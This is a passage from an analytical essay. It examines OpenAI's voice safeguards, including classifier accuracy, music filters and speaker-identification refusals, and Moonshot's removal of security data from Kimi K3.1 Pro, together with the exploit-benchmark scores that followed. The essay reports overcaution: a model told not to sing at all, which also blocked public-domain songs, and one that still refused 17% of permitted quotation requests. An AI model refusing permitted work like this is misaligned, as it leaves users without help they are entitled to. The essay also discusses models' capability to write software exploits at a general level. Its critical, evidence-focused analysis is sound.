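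OpenAI tested the classifier on recordings of other preset voices, of human voices, and of the model copying a voice from the prompt. It reported a recall of 1.0, meaning the classifier caught every wrong voice in the test. Precision, the share of flagged voices that were actually wrong, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

A recall of 1.0 is hard to interpret without knowing how many recordings OpenAI tested. For instance, if the classifier had caught all 300 wrong voices in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. OpenAI also counted only "meaningful" deviations from the approved voice, so the result depends on which deviations it considered meaningful.

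The precision figure is a poor guide to how often the classifier interrupted ordinary conversations. If the test contained 1,000 conversations with a wrong voice and 1,000 with the right one, a precision of 0.96 would mean about 42 false alarms, or 4.2% of the conversations with the right voice. At that rate, if the model used a wrong voice in only one real conversation in 1,000, the classifier would wrongly interrupt about 42 conversations for every one it correctly stopped. OpenAI doesn't give the mix of recordings in its test, so the real rate could be much lower or higher.

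OpenAI says that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English. The difference in precision is only one percentage point, which gives little idea of how serious the problem was. The share of ordinary conversations that the classifier cut off in each language would show this better.

OpenAI's restrictions on music were cruder. It trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material and added filters that blocked any output containing music. In an early trial of the voice feature, it also told the model not to sing at all, which ruled out both protected songs and those long out of copyright, such as a century-old public-domain lullaby.

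OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices, but still wanted it to name the source of a famous quotation. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. Correct answers about quotations also rose, from 70% to 83%, although the released model still failed on 17% of these permitted requests. The results for imitated voices include no such comparison, so they don't show whether the safeguards also made the approved voices less expressive.

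### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps in October 2026 and promised to let anyone download the weights by 4 November. It gave an earlier model, K3, much more training and found that K3 got better at breaking into software as the training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage, when the model learns by trial and error. For the public release of the weights, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

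Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing. The table gives the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21.

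| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The total of 21 tasks is inferred from the four percentages, which all fit it to the last decimal place. A multiple of 21 would fit too. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer without the security data. If two equally capable versions differed on only two tasks, one of them would do better on both half the time by chance. The drop of 9.5 points could therefore be noise, but the rise from seven tasks to 17 is much too large for that.

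Even if the drop is real, it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker could also make up for the drop with more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, five attempts would raise the released model's score to about 94%, more than the other version achieved with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would probably be smaller.

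The cuts did so little partly because Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned a great deal about software, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology out of the whole training process. Exploiting a flaw also depends on skills any good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. Moonshot kept the tasks that teach those skills, and its test supplied the source code and a hint. The filtered biology models likewise did well once the prompt contained the missing facts.

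Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. On its own test of 21 tasks, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, but the released model trails by only one task.

The test also leaves it uncertain how dangerous these models are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the earlier K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never ran code of its choosing, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. On Moonshot's test, K3 reached the same goal in a third of the tasks. K3's overall ExploitBench score of 32% isn't directly comparable to that result because it includes credit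 for partial progress.

The two tests use different software and give different amounts of help, so both results could be right. But scoring 81% on Moonshot's test doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could exploit 81% of flaws elsewhere. Attacks also involve more than writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI had K3 attack a simulated company network, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The cuts might have affected that kind of task more or less than they affected exploit writing.

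The cuts clearly didn't ruin K3.1 Pro's programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 61.2% on the company's own test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. K3.1 Pro might have improved more with the security data, but neither Constantin nor Maier reports a coding score for the version without the cuts.

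Collateral loss is most likely in defensive work, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. Scores for how well both versions find and fix flaws would therefore be useful, but Constantin and Maier give none.

Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing a comparison between two versions of the same model, and the result is not so favorable that it looks like advertising. An unpublished test can support a claim about direction, such as that K3.1 Pro is much better at exploiting software than K3. But it is weak evidence for the size of a small difference, because outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the runs. They can test the released weights, but without the other version they can't measure how much capability the cuts took from attackers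 or defenders.
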